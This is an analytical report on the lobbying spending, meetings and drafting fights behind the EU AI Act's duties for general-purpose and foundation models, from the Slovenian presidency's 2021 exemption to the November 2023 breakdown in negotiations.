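Corporate Europe Observatory adds up the lobbying budgets that technology companies and their associations declare in the Transparency Register. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the total at €151 million, an increase of 55.6 per cent in four years (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time*, 2025). That total covers 733 registered organisations (TechCentral.ie, *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation*, 2025). Meta alone spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025).

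A smaller figure, €73 million, has circulated since June 2026. It comes from a new report by the same two watchdogs on spending by large technology companies, covered in Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) explains that the new report counts only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. It leaves out hundreds of smaller organisations included in the €151 million, so the lower figure does not mean that the industry has halved its lobbying. Meta's budget is still €10 million.

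All these totals rely on companies' own reports of their spending, and the watchdogs believe the true amounts are higher. The totals also cover everything the industry lobbies on in Brussels, including the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the €113 million went on the AI Act, or on general-purpose models in particular.

TFS's entire budget, including research and conferences, was less than 2 per cent of the industry's lobbying budget. Staff numbers allow a rough comparison of lobbying alone. The industry had 699 full-time lobbyists in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, so its lobbying budget works out at about €162,000 per lobbyist. TFS declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists. If they cost as much as the industry's, TFS spent around €320,000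 on lobbying. Adding FLI's €446,619, which is for the following year, gives a combined total of roughly €770,000, or 0.7 per cent of the industry's. Even if only a tenth of the industry's lobbying money went on AI, companies outspent the two groups by about fifteen to one.

The gap has probably widened in industry's favour since then. According to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), industry had 890 full-time lobbyists by 2025, 437 of them with passes to Parliament, and they lobbied on AI more than any other subject in the first half of that year. FLI has also grown, with its total spending almost tripling between 2023 and 2025, but more than half of the 2025 total went to grants.

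Money on this scale pays for permanent staff close to lawmakers and for detailed drafting. A parliamentary assistant told Schyns that Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from Parliament and holds regular meetings, so it already knows the right people when a new law arrives. During the final negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the texts of the Commission, Parliament and Council, with reasons for each change. FLI also offered negotiators replacement wording, but its team of three had to choose which articles to work on.

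### Meetings with the Commission

The Commission publishes lists of the meetings that commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general hold with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI in these lists for 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them (87 per cent), and Google alone had ten. Civil society organisations had twelve and academics had one.

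TFS's record of meetings looks surprisingly good by comparison. LobbyFacts lists three on the Act itself in autumn 2023, two with the office of Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, and one with that of Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, who had presented the draft in 2021 with Margrethe Vestager. It also lists one meeting about strategic foresight in 2022 and two about putting the Act into practice in 2024.

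TFS's two full-time lobbyists obtained three such meetings, compared with Google's ten on AI that year. The comparison is inexact because the watchdog published its count in November and may have missed Google's last meetings of the year. It still suggests that money was not the only way to get a meeting with a commissioner's office. TFS held all three of its meetings by video link, one of the cheapest ways to lobby.

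Meetings with lower-ranking civil servants, which the Commission's lists leave out, would add to both sides' totals, and nobody can tell by how much.

### Meetings with members of Parliament

Corporate Europe Observatory made two counts of Parliament's meetings on AI, using data from Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's public records. The first set of data, copied from Parliament's website on 16 January 2023, contained 35,287 meetings of all kinds. The researchers selected meetings with "artificial intelligence", or a similar phrase in any language, in the title or a related field, and added those that mentioned Parliament's special committee on AI. They then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type.

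This left 1,012 meetings with 551 different lobbyists. Companies had 39 per cent of the meetings and trade associations 17 per cent. Academics and research institutes had 13 per cent, as did civil society. Public bodies accounted for most of the rest. The ten lobbyists with the most meetings were:

| Lobbyist | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Google | 28 |
| BEUC, the European consumer organisation | 18 |
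| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 11 |
| Meta | 10 |
| Bosch, Huawei, AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe | 9 each |

Neither FLI nor TFS is on the list, so each had at most nine recorded meetings. Three consumer or fundamental-rights organisations are on it. By these figures, the rights groups had much better access to Parliament than the catastrophic-risk groups, and campaigners told Schyns they found Parliament more receptive than the Council. But their access was uneven. Members of the European People's Party and Renew, the two main centre-right and liberal groups, held 61 per cent of the meetings with industry but only 23 per cent of those with civil society. Rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache belonged to Renew.

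The second count, based on data from 12 October 2023, found 277 meetings on AI since the start of that year, 225 of them before Parliament voted on its position in June. Companies and trade associations had 185, or two-thirds, up from 56 per cent for the period 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13 per cent to about 10 per cent. Members reported the most meetings, 67, in March, when the two rapporteurs proposed strict duties for systems such as ChatGPT. These included seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

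The method is simple and other researchers can repeat it, which is a strength because a campaign group did the counting. But a keyword count treats a meeting about AI in farming like one about foundation models, and misses a meeting on the AI Act listed under a heading such as "digital policy". A short courtesy call counts the same as an afternoon spent on amendments. The count also groups FLI with consumer organisations, if the researchers classed it as civil society at all. The figures are good evidence that industry had more meetings than its opponents, but they cannot show how many of the non-industry meetings concerned duties for model developers, or which camp had asked for them.

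### Contacts that nobody had to report

These counts are incomplete because most members of Parliament did not have to report their meetings at the time. The far-right Identity and Democracy group had recorded no meetings on AI by January 2023. Its two shadow rapporteurs did have to report, but they still had nothing on record after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Schyns highly doubted that they had met nobody. The counts also omit meetings with assistants. They therefore probably miss a good deal of FLI's work, because ready-made legal wording is most useful to the assistants who draft amendments. They miss company lobbying for the same reason.

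The counts do not cover the Council, so they omit both industry's contacts with national governments and FLI's early ones. Earlier research by Corporate Europe Observatory found that business lobbies outnumbered trade unions and NGOs at the Council by thirteen to one, which suggests that industry's lead was larger with governments than with Parliament. The French and Czech diplomats who chaired the talks in 2022 did not answer Schyns's request for comment.

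## How did general-purpose AI get into the text between 2021 and June 2023?

General-purpose AI first entered the text in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed that developers of such systems should have no duties under the Act. In May 2022 the French presidency proposed that they should have duties. That December the Council kept the duties but left most of their content to a later act of the Commission, and in June 2023 Parliament adopted separate duties for developers of foundation models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published draft articles with duties for general-purpose AI developers in March 2022, two months before the French text. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the US government argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that apply a model to a sensitive task.

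| Draft | Duties of the developer | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | None, unless it gives the system a regulated purpose itself | |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Most of the high-risk requirements, with a self-assessment | Developers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions; small and medium-sized firms |
| Council, December 2022 | The high-risk requirements, once the Commission has adapted them | The same two, with tighter wording |
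| Parliament, June 2023 | A separate list for foundation models, to meet before release | No equivalent |

### The Slovenian exemption

The Slovenian clause was Article 52a, and its wording appears in the French draft that deleted it, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Under the clause, selling or using a general-purpose system did not "by themselves only" make the system subject to the Act, whether or not the software was open source. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reason given in the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law. Such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", and the high-risk duties depended on an intended purpose. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary,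 also read the change as excluding general-purpose systems from the Act.

The article was stricter with customers. Anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, or built one into a regulated product, became the system's provider. The firm behind the recruitment tool would still have carried the provider's duties alone. An employer that pasted job applications straight into a general model would also have counted as a provider, a point the Commission's draft had left unclear.

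Still, the article gave others a clause to amend. National governments examined it in January 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute, by May many of them had commented on it, and several committees in Parliament had suggested changes or their own approaches.

### The duties that FLI proposed

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022, contained four new provisions ready to insert into the law.

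The first was a definition of a general-purpose system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or answering questions, and able to have several intended and unintended purposes. FLI used image recognition as an example. A system that can only look for signs of skin cancer has one purpose, one that can also look for potholes has two, and a general-purpose system can have many more. The definition therefore depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its developer said it was for.

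FLI's Article 4a required the developer to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The developer also had to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, check regularly for new risks and register the system in the EU database. Article 4b required an assessment before release that involved a notified body, which is a government-approved outside inspector. Under Article 4c, a customer that adapted a system could become a provider alongside the original developer, so that both had duties.

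Others also wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems. FLI credited Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP, with a version of its recommendation in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. In May FLI repeated its four provisions in a paper on general-purpose AI and added arguments from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that leaving these systems out would hurt small European firms, because they would have to make models built by others comply with the Act. It said some firms might find this technically impossible and lose access to the best models.

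FLI relied heavily on this commercial argument. In its papers, it wrote that the developers were almost exclusively large companies from the United States or China, and that hundreds of smaller businesses would have less to do if the developer had its system assessed once. It described the risks of biased, opaque or insecure systems and of unexpected abilities, but did not mention human extinction in its case for the four provisions.

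### The French draft of May 2022

On 13 May 2022 the French presidency deleted Article 52a and proposed three new articles. They covered any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as part of one, which includes almost every large language model.

Under the French draft, the developer of such a system would have to meet the rules on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as most of the rules on instructions for users. The draft left out the rules on automatic logging and human oversight, which depend heavily on the finished product. The developer would also have to assess its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity, monitor the system after release and keep the documentation for ten years. It would have to give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply,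 but could protect its trade secrets.

The high-risk requirements refer repeatedly to a system's intended purpose, so the French presidency had to decide how to apply them to systems without one. Its rule was that developers of general-purpose systems should read "intended purpose" as the system's possible use in a high-risk setting. In the recruitment example, the developer of the language model would have had to treat ranking job applicants as one of the model's purposes, even if no customer had yet thought of it.

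A developer could avoid all this by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. Rights researchers later attacked this exemption as a loophole, but the developer had to act in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if the developer had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. The developer also had to act against misuse once it learned of "statistically significant trends". A company selling a popular language model would have struggled to argue that it expected no misuse. Enforcement was the greater weakness, because the developer would be the first to judge whether it had acted in good faith.

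The French draft placed duties directly on developers, as FLI wanted, but not in the form FLI preferred. The definition covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform general functions, so it depended on the developer's intention rather than the system's abilities. Developers would assess themselves, without a notified body. The draft also exempted small and medium-sized firms, although a small company can build a widely used model.

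Governments discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Minutes that Schyns obtained record considerable debate. Some governments welcomed the new articles, and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission, which had originally seen no need for a definition, now supported one.

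### How companies and the US government answered

In April 2022, before the French draft appeared, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Politico conference sponsored by Google that general-purpose models should not have to follow the rules for high-risk systems. Voss and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, also spoke at the conference. After the draft came out, Google complained to the Commission that the draft "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a paper dated 11 July, Google added that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that developers would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The French draft of May did not require human oversight from these developers, so the objection about oversight fits better with proposals in Parliament to treat every general-purpose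 system as high-risk.

Microsoft went further in an open letter to the Czech presidency, which took over from France in July. It saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI and argued that nobody could comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for.

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft helped to create in 1988, promoted a joint letter in September 2022. It urged the EU to reject the proposals, arguing that they would affect AI development in Europe and hamper innovation. BSA said separately that most uses of general-purpose AI carried little risk and that developers "large and small" would face significant requirements, some of them technically impossible to meet. Allied for Startups, a network whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance advised its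 members not to sign. Its secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some members to do so.

The argument about small developers was a weak criticism of the Council's text because the French draft exempted them. The Czech presidency kept the exemption, tightening it only to stop large companies from using small partners to escape the rules. ALLAI had pointed out that a small firm building products on someone else's model had more to lose if the developer had no duties. Allied for Startups replied to Schyns that it forms its positions with its members and that many European start-ups would fall within the rules. The second claim could be true of start-ups that had outgrown the exemption or had ties to larger companies.

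Also in September, the US government gave the Czech presidency a non-paper, an unofficial position paper for negotiators. In it, the US described risk-management duties for all developers of general-purpose AI as "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". It wanted the law to distinguish the original developer from the organisation that puts the AI to a high-risk use. In a joint roadmap that December, the EU and US acknowledged that they might disagree about who should be responsible for assessing risks.

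In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). The public learned of the paper only on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament's vote, when Time magazine published Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). By then, OpenAI was publicly calling for stronger safeguards on AI.

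Schyns's report, the source for the Google, Microsoft, BSA and US documents, comes from an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying and may well have picked out the bluntest passages. But the general position is not in doubt, because BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, made similar points in its own statement. It argued that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and could cut Europe off from products that use such AI in high-risk areas. It asked for an impact assessment covering the fair division of responsibility between companies, and noted that nobody knew how the rules would affect open-source software.

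### Can a developer assess uses it does not know?

Industry's best argument, which even Boine and Rolnick concede, was that no developer can meet the high-risk requirements in advance for every use, because whether a system meets them depends on its purpose. A model that sorts customer emails acceptably may be far too unreliable to rank job applicants. Under the French draft, the developer would have had to consider the high-risk uses in all eight areas of Annex III, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. For each use, it would have had to guess who the customer was, whom the system would affect and what safeguards the customer would add.

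FLI replied that customers know how a model will be used, but only its developer can inspect the training data, test the model before anyone builds on it and correct a fault at its source. FLI also pointed out that product safety law already expects manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, including unintended ones. ALLAI added that voluntary help from the developer would not be enough, because the customer would still be responsible for the system while depending on the developer to fix it, and would have no proper way to seek redress.

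FLI conceded part of industry's argument, that developers cannot foresee every use, and the words "to the fullest extent possible" in its Article 4a allowed for this. It cited GPT-3, a model trained to process language that had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs, as evidence that the models needed oversight. But the example also supports industry's argument, because a developer that cannot predict its model's abilities will find it even harder to predict what customers do with them. It is a better argument for testing finished models than for forecasting their uses.

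The two sides were largely talking about different tasks. A developer can check where its data came from, test for common faults and write documentation without knowing any customer, but only the customer can check whether the tool treats that customer's applicants fairly or arrange for a person to review the rankings. The French draft began to divide the tasks this way by leaving out logging and human oversight, but it still took its requirements from a list written for systems with a known purpose.

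DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, wanted businesses to divide responsibilities by contract. This could work between two large companies, but a small firm with only one possible supplier would mostly have to accept that supplier's terms.

### The Council postpones the decision

The Czech presidency asked governments for written comments by 2 September 2022 and circulated a new draft on 23 September. The French duties no longer applied directly. Instead, the Council of the European Union wanted the Commission to specify them in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national governments. The Commission first had to assess the likely impact and consider technical feasibility.

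This became the Council's official position, its "general approach". The final version gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt the implementing act. Until then, developers would not have to meet the high-risk requirements or assess their systems. If the Commission missed the deadline, these duties would presumably have been delayed.

The list of requirements grew longer. The French presidency had selected certain articles, but the general approach referred to the whole chapter on high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, and let the Commission adapt it. The developer's duty to give information to companies building high-risk products did not depend on the implementing act, although the Commission could add details later. The firm making the recruitment tool could therefore have asked the model's developer for documentation under the Act, unless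 the developer had validly ruled out high-risk uses.

The exemption for such developers changed slightly. They now had to rule out "all" high-risk uses, where the French draft had said "any". They also had to respond to misuse even if it did not amount to a statistical trend, though their response only had to be proportionate.

Schyns believes that lobbying by technology companies and the US government led to the postponement, while acknowledging that the Council's secrecy makes this hard to trace. The timing is consistent with Schyns's explanation, since Google's paper arrived in July and the letters and the non-paper arrived around the time of the Czech draft. But some governments had already opposed any rules on general-purpose AI in May, and the Czech presidency says it based its draft on governments' written comments. Those governments may have listened to companies, or they may have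 had their own doubts about duties that nobody had assessed. They also had an institutional reason to like the new procedure, because member states would "keep the final say", according to the Council's summary.

Microsoft and BSA had asked the EU to drop the rules altogether, but the general approach kept the principle that developers of general-purpose AI should have duties.

Governments' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council of the EU's text on 18 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so ChatGPT had no part in the Council's decision. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December. The Council's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), described the result as a "delicate balance".

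### Parliament's groups disagree

Members of Parliament had meanwhile filed their amendments, and Schyns collected those on general-purpose AI by political group:

| Group | Proposal for developers of general-purpose systems |
|---|---|
| Greens; the Left | Treat every system with undetermined uses as high-risk |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | A limited conformity assessment covering risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
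| Renew (liberal) | Rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right-wing) | No duties for a general-purpose system by itself |

The Conservatives' amendment reused the wording of the deleted Slovenian article. At the other extreme, the Greens and the Left proposed applying all the high-risk rules to any system without a fixed use, however modest its abilities. The other two groups, like industry, held that a company adapting a model should be mainly responsible. But the groups' positions did not follow a simple left-right divide. The centre-right European People's Party wanted a list of duties close to the French one, while the liberals wanted only the requirements that FLI would have applied in full.

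In early 2023 it looked as if Parliament might postpone the matter too. A note in the margin of its working draft said that general-purpose AI would be "treated separately" after further discussion. In February, Schyns expected Parliament to follow the Council.

### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

By then ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing apps in history, and politicians wanted the Act to cover it, as Tech Monitor reported. Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT made the subject urgent and gave members an example that any voter could try.

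Parliament's negotiators first considered adding to the high-risk list any system whose text or images people could mistake for human work. This would have brought ChatGPT under the strictest rules, but it would also have covered many harmless uses, such as drafting a birthday speech. On 14 March the rapporteurs, Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a broader proposal for general-purpose AI. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reported that it included international benchmarks for compliance. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system before distributing or using it would count as the provider of a high-risk system. Fortune wrote that this could include Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's technology into its products.

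The AI Now Institute and other researchers published its policy brief on 13 April (Hendrix, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, 2023). One of the researchers was Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. According to Schyns, Google had fired her after she wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. The researchers directly answered industry's main argument by claiming that companies building on a model cannot undo its risks. They rejected the Council's exemption for developers that disclaim high-risk uses, but recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI as a good one to follow.

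Four days later, twelve members of Parliament, including both rapporteurs and Voss, a leading centre-right negotiator, published an open letter on "very powerful" AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that they wanted rules for tools beyond those already classed as high-risk. The signatories also called on AI laboratories to be more open with regulators and to ensure they "maintain control over the evolution" of their systems (Tudorache, Benifei and Voss, 2023). The rapporteurs and Voss were now publicly worried about control of advanced AI, which the catastrophic-risk groups had focused on from the start.

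### Separate duties for foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its official summary. A new Article 28b set out duties for the provider of a foundation model. They applied before release, whether the company sold the model by itself, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away as open-source software. The European Parliament wanted the provider to:

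- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remain;
- use only datasets that it has checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- test the model throughout development for performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts taking part in model evaluations;
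- limit the use of energy and other resources, once standards for this exist;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in the EU database.

Developers of generative AI also had to tell people they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

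Article 28b did not classify the model as high-risk. The high-risk rules still applied separately to systems with a high-risk use, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). In the recruitment example, the developer would check its data sources, test the language model and document it. The software firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to show that its tool suited the job and the applicants. Under a companion article, the developer would have to give the firm technical documentation and other necessary help.

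This arrangement addressed much of industry's objection, because most of the new duties did not require the developer to know a particular customer's purpose. It also met the main demand of FLI and the rights groups, that the developer should be responsible for problems only it can find and fix. Foreseeable risks remained difficult, because a developer would have to decide which of countless possible uses it should have foreseen, and the article gave little guidance on how far to look.

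Parliament also responded to the idea of leaving responsibilities to contracts by setting rules for those contracts. A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system would have to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier would give, and a small firm or start-up would not be bound by unfair terms that a company imposed on it.

The rules for an employer that used a general model directly became less clear than under the Slovenian draft. The employer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it made a "substantial modification" that turned the model into such a system. Pasting job applications into a chatbot changes the chatbot's purpose, but whether that modifies the system is debatable.

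Article 28b was more demanding and more predictable than the Council's version. It set out developers' duties in the law itself instead of leaving them to an implementing act. Small firms were not exempt, and developers could not avoid the duties by issuing a disclaimer. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* called the duties "extremely far-reaching and complex". The Future of Life Institute still did not get mandatory inspection by a notified body, but it told negotiators that July that Parliament had "rightfully" assigned most responsibility to developers. It also valued the information that small European firms would receive about the models inside their products.

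OpenAI had reason to be satisfied too. It had encouraged the separate category for foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as high-risk was gone. The International Business Times reported that Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's white paper at Time's request, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was right about the high-risk label. But OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council nine months before Parliament voted, and Google, Microsoft and several political groups also opposed the label, so the paper is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of why Parliament changed course. Parliament's text would also impose many new duties on OpenAI, including the copyright summary, and Parliament's negotiators now had to defend those duties against the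 Council's much looser text.

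## Why did the duties almost fall in the final negotiations?

The duties almost fell because France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, less than a month before the last scheduled negotiating session. In late October, Parliament, the Commission and Spain, which held the Council presidency, had seemed close to a deal with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They feared that legal duties would hold back European developers such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Negotiators settled the matter only in the final session, which ran from 6 December to the night of 8 to 9 December.

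### The executives' letter

On 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 people, most of them company executives, published an open letter to the EU institutions attacking Parliament's text. The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), warned that the law would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use, and that developers would face disproportionate costs and liability. It predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money, leaving Europe less productive than the United States.

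Individuals signed this letter, although Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as a letter from 150 companies. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Nobody signed for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Aleph Alpha. The Lincoln Daily News noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the other two so-called godfathers of AI alongside LeCun, had signed earlier letters calling for regulation.

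The signatories wrote that the EU must look at openness in model development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release, but they objected to fixing detailed rules in the Act. They wanted it to state broad principles, which an expert EU regulator would apply in dialogue with industry. One signatory, the law professor Philipp Hacker, had himself proposed requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. After the final deal, Hacker complained in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that the Act lacked mandatory basic safety standards.

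### Three tiers in October

Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, while the Council's position of December 2022 left the Commission to set most of the duties' content in a later act. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission suggested a compromise in which all developers would document and test their models and some would face further obligations, such as outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) bases its account of this proposal on a newsletter that quoted the news service Contexte.

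The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes how the Spanish presidency turned the idea into three tiers. Developers of any foundation model would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and do their own red-teaming (deliberately attacking the model to find its faults). "Very capable" foundation models, which the presidency wanted to identify by training compute, would also need red-teaming by approved outsiders. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very many registered users.

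Negotiators discussed the tiers on 24 October. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that they would meet again on 6 December and hoped that session would be the last. Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) mentioned a reported agreement on stricter obligations for "high-impact" models, supervised by a new AI Office in the Commission.

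Spain kept adding detail in early November. Its draft would have required a developer that licensed a general-purpose system to companies for high-risk purposes to name possible high-risk uses and give those companies the information they needed to comply, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The firm making the recruitment tool would therefore have had a legal right to help from the language model's developer. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, as well as the power to demand access to the models.

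### What Microsoft, Google and Meta asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers from Microsoft, Google and Meta through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. All three companies wanted lighter duties, but they differed on what the law should say.

Microsoft accepted a tier for the strongest models. In September it had welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", but asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company keeps off the market. In its updated position of 13 October, it wanted the Act to cover "only the most capable category of models", which would have left smaller developers with no duties. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the date as proof of inside knowledge, because the press reported the tiers four days later, on 17 October. However, Open Future had published its account of the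 Commission's two-tier idea on 3 October, so Microsoft could have learned the outline from there.

In a paper from the same month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems with many users. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. If negotiators insisted on an extra tier for these models, Google wanted them to define it by performance in tests and leave the details to voluntary codes. Corporate Europe Observatory goes further than the paper when it says Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

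Google spent much of the paper criticising thresholds based on training compute. Two developers might use the same amount of compute, it wrote, but only one might check its data for bias and keep testing the model after release. Better training methods can also produce the same performance with less compute, and small models such as Mistral 7B had done surprisingly well. Google compared using a compute threshold to judging a car by how it was made instead of crash-testing it. But it conceded that nobody had yet established reliable tests of this kind for AI. It also opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, arguing that qualified testers were scarce and might see several competitors' secrets.

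Meta sent governments its requests in a 134-page table that copied the layout of the negotiators' working document. Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed Parliament's requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta considered the requirement out of place in the Act. Google and Meta also objected to reporting environmental impact, while Microsoft wanted to report only energy efficiency.

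In August the US government had sent a second non-paper, which Politico reported. It suggested that the experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

Three former employees of Google and Meta founded Mistral AI in May 2023, and it raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, the French state secretary for the digital economy until 2022, was an adviser to the company and owned part of it. He had launched the executives' letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund had invested in Mistral. Over the summer Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. In September O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a new committee that advised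 the French government on generative AI. In October O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

Aleph Alpha had similarly close relations with the German government. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, appeared on a panel in October with the economy minister, Robert Habeck, and argued that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all". Habeck warned at the same event that smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha might struggle with rules that very large ones could manage. He also joined the press conference where Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding. The state of Baden-Württemberg already used the company's technology, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, hoped to bring the same system into the federal administration.

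Aleph Alpha's formal position was much milder than its founder's. On 24 October it issued a joint statement with the European AI Forum, an industry association, and the companies Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories rejected the compute threshold but not the idea of tiers. Under their proposal, every developer would document its model and red-team it internally. A developer that published its model, its risk analysis and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would also undergo regular red-teaming by outsiders approved by the AI Office, and independent audits after release. These duties were stricter than anything Google or Microsoft was willing to accept.

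How much the two start-ups influenced their governments remains uncertain. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) suspected that the governments changed position out of concern for them. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an academic commentary, states that the governments acted under pressure from them. Neither cites a document or a named official describing such pressure. The public record does show that ministers repeated the companies' concerns and praised them by name. It also suggests that France changed its position. A French spokesperson told TIME that the country had defended "proportionate and balanced regulation" from the start, but the French presidency had proposed duties for developers in May 2022, a year before Mistral existed. A presidency drafts compromises for all governments, so that text may never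 have matched France's own preference.

### The breakdown in November

French and German leaders had signalled the change before it reached the negotiations. After a joint cabinet meeting in October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said that Germany and France did not want to affect the development of models in Europe, and President Emmanuel Macron warned against rules that stifle innovation. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in early November, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "before regulating, we must innovate".

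On 9 November, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models in the Council's working party on telecommunications. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on the subject because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP that the Act had "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing at that moment, and a few days later put it at 50-50 (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Early reports named only France and Germany as wanting to withdraw the tiers. Italy's support became public with a joint paper on 18 November.

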